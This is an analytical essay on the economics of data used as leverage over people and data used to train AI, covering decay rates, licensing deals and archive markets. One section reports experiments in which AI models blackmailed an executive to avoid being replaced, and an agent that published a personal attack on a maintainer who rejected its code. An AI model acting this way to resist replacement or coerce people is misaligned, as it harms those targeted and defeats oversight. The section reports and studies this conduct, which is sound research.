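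Pauly tests the argument about promises on cases from nuclear diplomacy, where the target is a government and the leverage data is evidence of a secret weapons programme. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein concluded that sanctions on Iraq would continue whether or not he let inspectors in, and he stopped making concessions. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya feared that admitting to a nuclear programme would reveal new crimes and invite an attack. American and British officials privately showed the Libyans what their spies had already learned, so that Libya would reveal little new by confessing, and Libya gave up the programme in 2003. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to topple Gaddafi, which probably made such promises harder to believe.

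Governments that hold proof of wrongdoing don't always use it for blackmail. Pauly and Nutt (2021), in *Caught Red-Handed*, argue that a state with a lot of leverage can threaten to publish the proof while letting the wrongdoer save face in private. A state with less leverage tends to share the proof with others who have more or, if it distrusts their intentions, to publish it. A secret's value to its holder therefore depends partly on what else the holder can do to the target.

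Criminals have a harder time making believable promises. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, discusses the 2017 WannaCry attack, which locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. The attackers gave victims little reason to expect their files back if they paid, and after a week only about 300 had done so. WannaCry's victims stood to lose files, but people threatened with exposure also have to judge whether paying will prevent the harm.

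Gangs that steal data can't be trusted to delete it. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026, the Icarus group stole millions of customer records, including sales messages and pricing details, through the software supplier Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group had kept the victims' names and samples of the data. Coveware reports that in the same quarter only 15% of its clients paid when attackers had stolen data without locking any files, a record low. Coveware is openly sceptical of paying, so the rate among other companies may be higher.

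Stolen data can give leverage even when few victims pay. The average ransom payment reported by Coveware rose 176% in that quarter to about $1.9 million, while the median fell to $150,000. Silent Ransom's attacks on prominent law firms were a major reason for the gap. If exposing clients' legal secrets would cost a firm $50 million, paying $1.9 million makes sense even if it lowers the chance of exposure by only four percentage points.

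### When a model reads the mailbox

In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment in which AI models often resorted to blackmail after coming across a compromising fact in a company's email. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios. In the best-known scenario, the model had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers left the model with only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail.

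Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* reports rates of 65% to 96% among leading models that faced both replacement and a conflict with their assigned goal. The models often chose blackmail explicitly. For example, a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes written reasoning in which GPT-4.5 called using the executive's sensitive personal information its best strategic move.

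No developer had trained these models on the mailbox, because Anthropic had invented the company. The leverage came from one fact in the model's context. Training had supplied everything else, including the knowledge that people hide affairs and the ability to word a threat, and the model could have used both just as well with any other executive's secret.

The experiment covers only some of the steps between having a record about someone and that person responding to a threat. The researchers supplied the emails and the name, and made the affair real within the scenario. The model had to recognise that it could use the affair as leverage and write the threat. No real executive had to decide whether to give in, so the percentages measure how often models attempted blackmail, not how often it would have worked.

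Anthropic's own researchers raised the main objection to the experiment's realism, writing that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm" and that a real deployment would usually offer other options. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) adds that Claude seems to have read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These objections make the percentages a poor guide to how often an office assistant would blackmail its employer. They offer less reassurance that a model couldn't find the leverage if somebody asked it to.

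Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did better partly because they were trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowers the measured rate of blackmail without improving behaviour on their broader tests, and they did not use it for later models. They also tried training on conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Only 3 million tokens of these worked as well on the test as about 28 times as much data made of near-copies of the test, and they also improved behaviour elsewhere.

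A perfect score on a well-known test is not conclusive, because the model may have recognised the scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) re-ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on models from several developers. The models clearly refused the espionage, and in the blackmail runs they either refused or reached their length limit while still deliberating. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a model may recognise a simulation without writing that it does.

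Lynch and colleagues also describe a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personalised attack on him to make him reverse the decision. By the formula above, this was a clumsy attempt at coercion, because the agent had already done the harm it could have threatened. The maintainer had little to gain by giving in unless he thought that doing so would get the article taken down or stop the agent from publishing something worse.

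## What happens to the value when others hold the same data

If a second company gets the pump maker's archive, the first company's copy doesn't change. But the copy's value to the first company may fall a lot or not at all, depending on what the company wanted the archive for.

### Why firms hoard data they could share

Jones and Tonetti, the economists who described data as nonrival, treat it as an input to production alongside labour. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's output is

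Y = D^η × L

where L is the number of workers, D is the amount of data the firm can use, and η sets how much data matters. They use η = 0.06, a rough guess based on data making up about 5% of the economy. Doubling the workers doubles output. Doubling the workers and the data multiplies output by 2^1.06, or about 2.08, so a larger operation gets slightly more out of each worker. Economists call this increasing returns.

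Sharing data adds a larger gain. Suppose eleven makers of self-driving cars each collect one unit of driving data, and a rival's data is as useful to each firm as its own. If they all share, each firm has eleven units instead of one, and none loses the use of its own data. With η = 0.06, sharing raises output per worker by about 15%.

Firms hold data back anyway, because a competitor that learns from it may take over their market. In Jones and Tonetti's main numerical example, a firm that sold all its data could expect to last only about five years, so firms sell just 13% of their data. The best level for society would be 56%, even after allowing for people's wish for privacy. Jones and Tonetti explain in a shorter account that replacing a firm hurts its shareholders much more than it hurts society, because the knowledge of how to make the product survives. If consumers owned the data and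 couldn't promise any firm exclusive access, they would sell 49% of it.

These percentages illustrate the argument and don't measure any real economy. The most dramatic result is that a ban on data sales leaves people as badly off as if their consumption were 60% below the best case. That result depends on firms across the economy being able to learn from each other's data, and a commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, questions whether they can. It cites the bankruptcy of the casino operator Caesars Entertainment, in which assessors valued the customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report warned that another company would have trouble fitting it into its own programme. It also cites interviews in which engineers and executives saw little use for exported Facebook data in building a competitor. If firms could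 learn only from their own customers, the gain from sharing would disappear. But the commentary goes too far in claiming that the equations would break down, since Jones and Tonetti solve that case when they model the ban.

The objection is weaker for the text that developers use to train language models. Caesars' records are mostly useful for selling to Caesars' customers, but any developer can use the pump maker's emails to train a model to do office work.

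Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out personalised prices and decisions such as refusing to insure someone in poor health. It treats people's dislike of sharing their data as a harm, but doesn't cover what a firm could gain at a person's expense by knowing something about them.

### Gains from knowing something first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, shows how one person can profit from a fact that is worth nothing to the group as a whole. Suppose each member of a community will receive 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. Members can trade claims to that corn in advance. A claim to one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and one after a bad harvest costs 0.5.

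One member of a community secretly learns that the harvest will be good. She sells her claims to 80 units of corn payable if the harvest is bad, which she alone knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. She uses that corn to buy claims to another 133 units payable if the harvest is good, so she ends up with 333 units instead of 200. The extra 133 units come from the people who traded with her. If everyone had heard the news before trading, nobody would have bought the worthless claims, and each member would have ended up with 200. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the news, however much one member would pay to hear it first.

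The competitor's gain from the finance director's email is of this sort. The pump maker loses the $15 million that the competitor saves on the asking price, and the factory's output doesn't increase. From society's point of view, anything the competitor spends to get the email is wasted, and so is anything the pump maker spends to protect itself.

Hirshleifer's result changes if the news comes early enough to affect production. Suppose that each member can give up one unit of corn now to plant a crop that yields 25 more units if the harvest is good, or one that yields 24 more if it is bad. At the prices above, the good-harvest crop is worth 7.5 units of today's corn and the bad-harvest crop is worth 12. The informed member plants for a bad harvest even though she knows the harvest will be good, because she can sell the worthless claims to people who don't know this. If the news were public,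 everyone would plant for a good harvest and the community would have more corn.

Leverage data can have social value for the same reason. If the head of sales has been steering orders to the supplier, and the pump maker has overpaid for parts because of it, the board could stop this once it knew, but a blackmailer who takes money to keep quiet prevents that.

Hirshleifer's trader also has a reason to spread the news once she has bought her claims, because that will raise their price. The blackmailer usually needs to keep the secret from spreading, so must worry about who else knows it.

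### When several people know the secret

In the earlier example, the head of sales would pay a blackmailer at most $30,000, the figure given by (p − q)H. Now suppose that n more people learn about the stake, and that each of them independently exposes it with probability r, whether or not the head of sales pays. Paying helps only if all of them stay quiet, which happens with probability (1 − r)^n. The most the head of sales will pay becomes

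(p − q)H × (1 − r)^n

With three other holders who each have a 20% chance of talking, the factor is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the $30,000 falls to $15,360.

| Other holders | Each has a 1% chance of talking | Each has a 20% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $29,700 | $24,000 |
| 3 | $29,109 | $15,360 |
| 10 | $27,131 | $3,221 |

One other holder who gossips weakens a blackmailer's position more than ten who are discreet. The number of holders also matters less if they tend to act together. If there is a 20% chance that all three others talk and an 80% chance that none do, the limit is $24,000, the same as with one other holder.

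The formula doesn't cover cases where other holders also want money. Whether they expose the secret then depends on whether they get paid, and the head of sales may have to pay all of them to be safe at all. The victims of the Klue theft faced a version of this problem, since two criminal groups held some of their data.

Sharing leverage data doesn't always make it less useful. Suppose two police agencies in allied countries are tracking the same smuggler and want to know where he will be on Thursday. If the first agency gives the second a copy of his phone's location history, the first can still forecast his movements as well as before, and its forecast may improve if the second sends back his hotel bookings. Neither agency loses by sharing because both want the same outcome, unlike rival bidders for a factory, who can't both have it.

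Sharing can still harm the agencies if it makes a mistake more likely. If one of them questions the smuggler's driver and the smuggler throws away his phone, both lose their source. This danger differs from the blackmailer's because it comes from the target finding out, which could just as easily happen through the first agency.

### Selling the same text to several developers

Training data seems to be widely shared, at least when its owners license it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 publicly reported data deals and find that most licences are non-exclusive. Shutterstock, for example, has licensed its images and videos to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million each. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title and remained free to license them to others. It split the fee equally with the authors.

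Reddit has sold access to its users' posts more than once. CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) describes a licence to Google for $60 million a year, announced in February 2024, and another to OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Reddit bounces on report that it's in talks with Google, OpenAI* gives the same price for the OpenAI deal. By then, Reddit was seeking new contracts with variable prices.

Being able to sell the same posts many times doesn't guarantee many buyers. In August 2026, Reddit reported quarterly results without any new data licences, and its shares fell 21%, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Its sales had grown 61% to $805 million, mostly from advertising. The fall shows how high investors' hopes for licensing had been, but it is weak evidence that the posts had become less useful to developers.

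The best-known supposedly exclusive licence may also not be exclusive. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, as exclusive, and cite it as an example of buyers paying extra for exclusivity. But News Corp has since licensed its American and British content to Meta, and TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* says that Meta may use it for training. Either the OpenAI deal was exclusive in a narrower sense than the label suggests, or the label is wrong.

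News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta have similar prices. OpenAI's deal averages at least $50 million a year, and Meta will pay up to $50 million a year for at least three years, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*. If most of the archive's value had come from being the only developer to hold it, Meta should have got a large discount. But the comparison is loose because OpenAI pays partly in credits for its own services, and Meta is also paying to show current news to its users.

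A licence can also let a developer train on data without taking a copy away. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, guywj points out that the owner of a fixed dataset loses its bargaining power over a developer once the training run ends, because it can't take back what the model has learned. Ukraine lets American partners train on millions of drone combat videos without handing over the files, and a centre in its defence ministry can change the terms or cut off access. This stops a partner from passing the videos on, but not from keeping the trained model. In the same essay, guywj warns that a developer could get so much from one bulk training run on British health records that it might not need updates for years.

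### What keeps a developer ahead

Two developers can both benefit from the same data without either gaining a lead. The 1,700 programming tasks from Surge AI raised one model's score on DeepSWE by about 12 percentage points. If two developers start with copies of that model and only one buys the tasks, it leads by that amount. If the other then buys them too, the lead disappears, though the first developer's model is no worse. The second sale is harmless to a developer that only wants a better product, but it cancels the whole benefit for one that wants to beat its competitor.

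Developers therefore have good reason to keep some of their data to themselves. They can train on conversations with their own users, which competitors don't have, or pay experts to write new examples. But experts' work isn't always exclusive, since Mercor, a company that connects experts with AI labs, works for several labs at once. Some buyers buy a stake in the supplier. The largest deal that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark as exclusive is Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI, which organises the labelling of training data, for $14.3 billion.

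Secrecy can protect a developer's lead even when competitors can buy the same text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that there is no public data on which datasets each AI firm uses and how its models perform as a result. Two developers might license the same Reddit posts, but neither would know which posts the other threw out, how it rewrote the rest or what it mixed them with. These choices can matter a great deal, as they did in the experiments on selecting and rewriting training data, but because developers keep them secret, it is hard to say how much of any real developer's lead comes from them.

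Unlike most data, test questions lose much of their value when a model trains on them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and a test contains 1,000 of them. If the model saw 200 of the questions in training and memorised the answers, it gets those 200 right along with 60% of the other 800. It scores 68%, and nobody can tell from the score that its ability hasn't changed. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say that leaks like this create "practical rivalry". Any number of developers can use the questions at once, so they aren't rival in the strict sense, but like the pump maker's price floor, they are worth more while few have seen them.

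A competitor can also copy some of what a model has learned without seeing its training data. In a method called distillation, it sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them as demonstrations. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used one of OpenAI's models to write 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, and trained a small open-weight model called Alpaca on them. The *NaturalThoughts* experiments likewise used reasoning written by a stronger model.

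A copier using distillation learns only from the answers it requests, and it needs a capable model of its own to start with. Developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs of their models, and they can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's full reasoning. They can't hide the answers, though, because customers pay for those. To rule out distillation, a developer would have to keep the model for its own staff and give up the revenue from selling access.

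## How fast each kind loses value

Data can lose value even when nobody else has a copy, because the world it describes changes. A password in the pump maker's archive stops working once its owner changes it, whereas a thread about correcting a quote may be almost as good for training in ten years. But some training text loses half its usefulness in three years, and some leverage data remains useful after the person it describes has died.

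### Measuring age in fresh text

In *Time and the Value of Data* (2020), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured how a dataset ages by how much newer data would do the same job. They trained a language model on Reddit posts from one month, measured its prediction error on posts from a later month, and worked out how much text from the later month would have trained a model equally well. After roughly seven years, 100 megabytes of old posts did only as well as 50 megabytes of new ones, so the old posts had lost half their value.

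In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues then compared Reddit's forums with each other. They trained models on between 1.25 million and 40 million words from each period and fitted a curve relating the loss to the amount of text, which they could use to find how much fresh text would produce any given loss. The share of value left after t years roughly followed e^(−μt), where μ is the rate of decay, so the half-life is ln 2/μ. The last column below applies the decay formula to a five-year-old dataset.

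| Forum | Half-life in years | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|
| History | 169 | 98% |
| Relationships | 67 | 95% |
| Technology | 12.8 | 76% |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 | 66% |
| Politics | 4.6 | 47% |
| World news | 3.0 | 31% |
| Hockey | 2.8 | 29% |

The figure for history is an extrapolation from posts written between 2012 and 2018. Its standard error alone gives a range of about 130 to 250 years, and it shows only that the posts lost hardly any value during the study. Value also declined less smoothly than the formula implies. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value during 2015 and were least valuable in February 2016, as the American presidential campaign changed what people argued about. The value of old hockey posts rose and fell with the season.

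These results are now mainly of historical interest. The model was a small variant of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 44.9 million weights, and the ranking of the forums is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. The measure also counts only how well old posts help a model predict new posts in the same forum. A political argument from 2012 does little to help a model predict the names people would mention in 2016, but the model can still learn from it how people argue.

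Valavi and colleagues also proved that even an unlimited supply of old data can be worth only a limited amount of new data. The scaling law described earlier helps to explain this. Suppose that training on old text leaves an extra loss δ on new text, and that adding more of the same old text can't remove it. Then the amount of fresh text that would do equally well is given by

B/D_fresh^β = δ + B/D_old^β

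The right-hand side can't fall below δ, however large D_old is. With the 2024 re-fit's constants and an invented δ of 0.05, 15 trillion old tokens are worth about 1.1 trillion fresh ones, and infinitely many would be worth about 4.3 trillion. By this measure, a large dataset ages faster than a small one from the same month, because a small dataset is limited mainly by its size. A half-life measured on 100 megabytes therefore can't be applied directly to a modern training run.

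### Facts age faster than skills

Larger and more recent experiments confirm that models predict text less well the further it is in time from their training data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained models with 411 million weights, each on a single year of web text. They tested every model on every year and compared it with the model trained on the test year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between training year and test year, and it was larger when models predicted later text than when they predicted earlier text.

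Some of this drift comes from changes in how the data was collected, not from changes in the world. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web crawls supply much of the text that developers use, widened its coverage in 2017, which doubled the number of websites in one of the three datasets and tripled it in the other two. So for a model trained on 2015 pages, the later pages were newer and also came from different sites.

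Neither a larger model nor a little extra training seems to fix the problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on old Polish texts, cites a 2021 finding that scale alone does not fix it. *Pretrainer’s Guide to Training Data*, which experimented with 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each, reports that fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task) does not fix it either.

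General ability, however, depends much less on the date of the text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) assembled 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024 and trained models with 3 billion weights on them. A model trained only on pages from May 2013 averaged 48.5 on 22 tests of knowledge and language understanding, while one trained on twice as much text, drawn from the whole period, averaged 50.6. The date mattered more when models were tested on web pages from after their training data ended. There, their loss was typically about 0.15 higher than the loss of the model trained on the whole period. That is a large difference, since doubling the training text may lower the loss by a few hundredths.

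How fast data loses value also depends on its subject. Li and colleagues updated their models month by month and tried mixing old pages in with the new ones. The old pages helped with questions about mathematics and with the documentation for NumPy, a programming library that dates from 1995. But they made the models worse at answering general programming questions and at predicting the documentation for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Pages from 2013 contain nothing about PyTorch, and training on them leaves less time for pages that do.

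How a developer uses the text also affects how old a model's knowledge appears. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares one model with 6 billion weights, trained on web crawls in date order, with another trained on shuffled crawls. Each was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, though the periods covered differed slightly. The two scored about the same on general tests, but the model trained in date order knew more recent facts, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. A model trained on shuffled data may favor older facts because more pages repeat them, so outdated knowledge may be partly due to the training method rather than the age of the data.

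Text more than a century old can still train a working language model, even though some of its facts are out of date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from library books. The model got 43% of the questions right on an easy multiple-choice science test, compared with 51% for OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model from 2019 and 77% for a recent Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Another team's model, trained on text from before 1931, scored 56% on the same test. The scores don't isolate the effect of age, because the models differ in size and in how much text they saw, and the old books contain many scanning errors.

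Specialised data can age much faster. When Thomas and colleagues trained a model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, labelled examples from the most recent year beat an equal number drawn from all earlier years by 2.63 percentage points on average. For extra training on medical abstracts, the latest year was always the best choice, but for scientific preprints it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. *PRAGMA* (2026), which describes a model of customer behaviour built by the financial company Revolut, limits its training data to 25 months, partly because older records reflect product features and habits that no longer exist. (Computing cost was another reason.)

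### Tasks that a model has already mastered

Graded tasks can lose their training value even if nothing in the world changes. Reinforcement learning favours a model's better attempts at a task over its worse ones, so a task teaches nothing when all the attempts are equally good. For a task marked simply as pass or fail, which the model passes with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include at least one pass and one failure is

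1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

Some reinforcement learning methods compare a model's attempts at the same task and learn from them only if some pass and some fail. With eight attempts, the chance of this is 99% when the model passes half the time, 57% when it passes 90% of the time, and 8% when it passes 99% of the time. It is also 8% when the model passes 1% of the time, so a task can be worth little at first, become valuable as the model improves, and then become nearly worthless again.

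The speed of this ageing depends on how fast models improve, not on how much time passes. A set of programming tasks may no longer improve a leading lab's model but still be ideal for a developer two years behind. Partial marks can keep a task useful for longer, because two failed attempts may still pass different numbers of checks. Mastered tasks may also help a model retain a skill while it trains on something else, much as old web pages helped Li and colleagues' models remember what they had learned. But to keep improving its model, a developer needs a supply of harder tasks, even in a subject such as mathematics, where the right answers never change.

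### Gradual and sudden loss of leverage

Leverage data can lose accuracy gradually. A year of location records gives a fairly good forecast of where a guard will be next Tuesday, but the forecast gets worse as the guard changes shifts, joins a different gym and starts dating someone across town. An outdated forecast is still of some use to its holder, just as old text is to an AI developer.

More often, leverage disappears all at once. A stolen password keeps its full value until its owner changes it, and then it is worth nothing. A compromising fact about an official may stop being useful when the official leaves office, and a secret loses the value of being exclusive when a newspaper prints it. Conduct can also stop being shameful or punishable. Federal prosecutors in the United States generally have five years to bring charges, so a blackmailer who threatens to report an old fraud may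 be able to threaten only embarrassment once that period ends.

The target can often cause this sudden loss of value deliberately, by changing the password or confessing. An office can't make its old emails less useful as training data in the same way. If the pump maker discovers that a developer has its archive, it can change every password and sell the factory to somebody else, but a model can still learn as much from the quotes the pump maker's staff corrected.

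A sudden loss is also harder for the holder to notice. Someone relying on an old price floor may not know that the board has revised it, and could make an insulting offer or pay too much. The holder of a batch of old secrets may have to spend money finding out which still work.

### Adding up the risks

A simple survival model, of the kind that insurers use for deaths, can combine several ways of losing leverage. Suppose somebody holds a secret about an official. Three things could end its usefulness: the official could leave office, the secret could come out in some other way, or the conduct could stop mattering. Give these the yearly hazards 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, where a hazard is the rate at which an event strikes whatever has survived so far. (These numbers are invented.) If the hazards are constant and independent, they add up, and the chance that the secret is still useful after t years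 is

S(t) = e^(−(0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10)t) = e^(−0.5t)

The secret has a half-life of ln 2/0.5, or about 1.4 years, and an 8% chance of surviving five years. Any one of the three risks alone would give a longer half-life. It would be 2.8 years if leaving office were the only risk, and 6.9 years if changing attitudes were the only one.

The formula resembles the one for Reddit posts, but here a half-life of 1.4 years means that after that time a single secret is equally likely to be fully useful or useless, whereas a dataset with the same half-life would be half as useful. The difference matters less to somebody who holds thousands of secrets, since about half of them will still be useful.

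Assuming one constant hazard for a large collection can also make it look more perishable than it is. Suppose somebody has 100 secrets, half with a hazard of 1 per year and half with a hazard of 0.05. The average hazard is 0.525, which would leave about 7 useful secrets after five years. About 39 would actually still be useful, nearly all of them from the half with the lower hazard. A big archive loses value quickly at first, as passwords and price floors expire, and then slowly, because most of the remaining facts are long-lasting.

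The model also leaves out events that make a fact more valuable. A foolish message from a student may give no leverage until the student runs for parliament thirty years later.

### What official figures suggest

Several agencies measure how often facts about people go out of date, though none publishes a half-life for blackmail material. Half of American employees had been with their employer for less than 4.1 years in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*. If everyone had the same constant chance of leaving and employers hired at a steady rate, half of today's employees would also leave within the next 4.1 years, a hazard rate of about 0.17 per year.

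Real workers differ a good deal. If they all had that hazard, about 16% would have been in their jobs for a year or less, and 18% for ten years or more. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) puts the actual share at a year or less at 20.6%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer* gives a much higher figure than 18% for ten years or more, though for a somewhat older group. As with the 100 secrets, many jobs end quickly and a large minority last for a long time.

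Government staff stay with their employer longer than private-sector staff do. In January 2024, median tenure was 6.5 years in the federal government and 3.5 years in the private sector, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025). All else equal, a foreign intelligence service's list of civil servants should go out of date more slowly than a competitor's list of the pump maker's staff. The most senior officials are an exception, because many leave when the government changes.

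Home addresses last a little longer than jobs. Census Bureau surveys from the early 2020s found that roughly 8% to 13% of Americans moved in a year, depending on the survey, which implies a half-life of about five to eight years. For phone numbers, the Federal Communications Commission estimated in 2018 that about 35 million a year are disconnected and become available to somebody else. That is probably 4% to 9% of the several hundred million American numbers in use, which implies a half-life of around 7 to 17 years. An outdated number is a particular nuisance to whoever holds the record, because it may now lead to a stranger.

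These figures are only loosely related to leverage. A new job doesn't make an old affair less embarrassing to a married person, and a blackmailer can usually find a new address. The figures are most relevant when the leverage depends on the person's job, as with an employee who has access to a safe.

Rules on government secrets give a rough idea of how long the most sensitive facts can stay dangerous. Under Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, American agencies had to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after 25 years. They could keep some categories secret for up to 50 years. Records that would clearly reveal the identity of a human intelligence source or the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction could stay secret for up to 75 years, and longer if a review panel agreed. These deadlines reflect officials' caution rather than measurements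 of how fast secrets lose value, and many secrets become harmless far sooner. Still, officials expected an informant's name, a clear case of leverage data, to remain as sensitive as a bomb design for half a century or more. An informant's family may face reprisals even after the informant dies.

### Facts that don't expire

Some facts about people hardly change. People can't replace their fingerprints as they would a password, so a stolen set could help an impostor for as long as security systems accept fingerprints, though added checks could make it less useful.

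A person's genome is even more durable. It stays almost the same throughout life, and because relatives share much of it, it also contains information about children who haven't been born yet. A genome record may become more useful over time, since researchers keep learning what particular variants mean. An insurer or a hostile government that found nothing of interest in a genome in 2026 might find something in 2046.

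Information about a past act stays true, but it can lose its value as leverage. If a company's head of sales hid a stake in a supplier in 2024, a confession tomorrow could end the leverage. Information about war crimes and murder is among the longest-lasting leverage, because exposure can harm the culprit for the rest of their life.

### Where the ranges overlap

The half-lives in this table measure different things. For text, they show how long it takes for a dataset to become worth only as much as a fresh one half its size. For facts about people, they estimate how long it takes for half the facts to stop being true or useful.

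| Data | Main use | Rough half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Leverage | Until the owner changes them | No general figure |
| A secret about an official | Leverage | 1.4 years | Invented hazards |
| Records of bank customers' behaviour | Training | Perhaps a few years | 25-month window in *PRAGMA* |
| Posts about world news | Training | 3 years | Valavi and colleagues |
| Where someone works | Leverage | 4 years | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
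| Home addresses | Leverage | 5 to 8 years | Census Bureau surveys |
| Posts on all subjects | Training | 8 years | Valavi and colleagues |
| Phone numbers | Leverage | 7 to 17 years | Estimate from the 2018 figure |
| Informants' identities | Leverage | Possibly decades | Declassification rules |
| Posts about history | Training | Too long to measure well | Valavi and colleagues |
| Genomes and fingerprints | Leverage | A lifetime or more | Biology |
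| Graded tasks | Training | Until models master them | Depends on the model |

How fast data loses value depends mostly on how fast its subject changes, and both kinds of data include subjects that change quickly and subjects that barely change. The usual contrast, that data giving leverage over people ages faster than training data, holds when comparing passwords with text that teaches general skills. It doesn't hold as a general rule, because somebody's home address is likely to stay correct for longer than posts about world news keep half their training value.

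### Stock and flow

When data ages quickly, a continuing supply is worth more than a large stock. Suppose a company collects one unit of data a year and old data loses value at a yearly rate λ. Its data can never be worth more than 1/λ fresh units, because at that point the old data loses value as fast as new data adds it. The limit is 4.3 years' worth of collection at the half-life for world news and 244 years' worth at the half-life for history.

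If a newcomer starts with no data but collects it twice as fast as an established company that has already reached its limit, the newcomer catches up after exactly one half-life. That takes three years for world news and 169 years for history, so an old archive protects its owner in history but hardly at all in world news. Valavi and colleagues similarly advise small firms to build up a stock first and then, as they collect data faster, to discard older data that has begun to make their models less accurate. They also cite a study by Chiou and Tucker that found little evidence that old search records improve a search engine's results.

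The calculation assumes that old data, once its value is discounted, is interchangeable with new data, which isn't quite true. Li and colleagues' models forgot what they had learned from earlier web pages when they were trained only on new ones. Mixing old and new pages gave the best results on general web text, so even a developer with a large supply of new data has reason to keep its old data.

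The same arithmetic applies to leverage. Suppose one intruder steals 100 useful secrets from a company in one night, while a second keeps access to its email and learns 10 new secrets a year. With the invented hazard of 0.5, the second intruder has more working secrets after about 3.6 years, despite having learned only 36 in total. Only the second intruder also finds out when the board changes its price floor. This advantage lasts only as long as the access, which the company can end by finding the intruder and locking them out. If the secrets were genomes, the first intruder would stay ahead for about ten years, and locking them out after the theft wouldn't make the stolen data any less useful.

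## Company archives and trained models that serve both purposes

In the hypothetical case of the pump maker's archive, a competitor wanted two threads and an AI developer wanted the rest. AI developers and their suppliers now buy real archives like this, mostly from companies that have failed. Buyers and sellers usually agree to remove names first, which should keep most of the training value and remove most of the leverage. Whether it does depends on what someone could reconstruct from the records and what a model trained on them retains.

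### The market in workplace records

In April 2026, SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, launched Asset Hub, a marketplace where closing companies can sell their code, chats, emails and internal documents. Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* (2026) reports that the captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of records through SimpleClosure for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Most sellers get less, as the nearly 100 deals SimpleClosure had handled by April typically paid $10,000 to $100,000, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026). By October it had handled more than 150, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). One founder in that article got about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its files and chats.

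The buyers are AI labs and the companies that supply them, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. Some of them also approach companies that haven't failed. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced in June 2026 that the software company HubSpot was acquiring it, Mercor offered Warmly up to $300,000 for its chats, code, documents and meeting transcripts, according to the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报, in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). Warmly's chief executive turned down this and several similar offers. According to the same article, Protege, a company that prepares data for sale, had handled at least $100 million of deals by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

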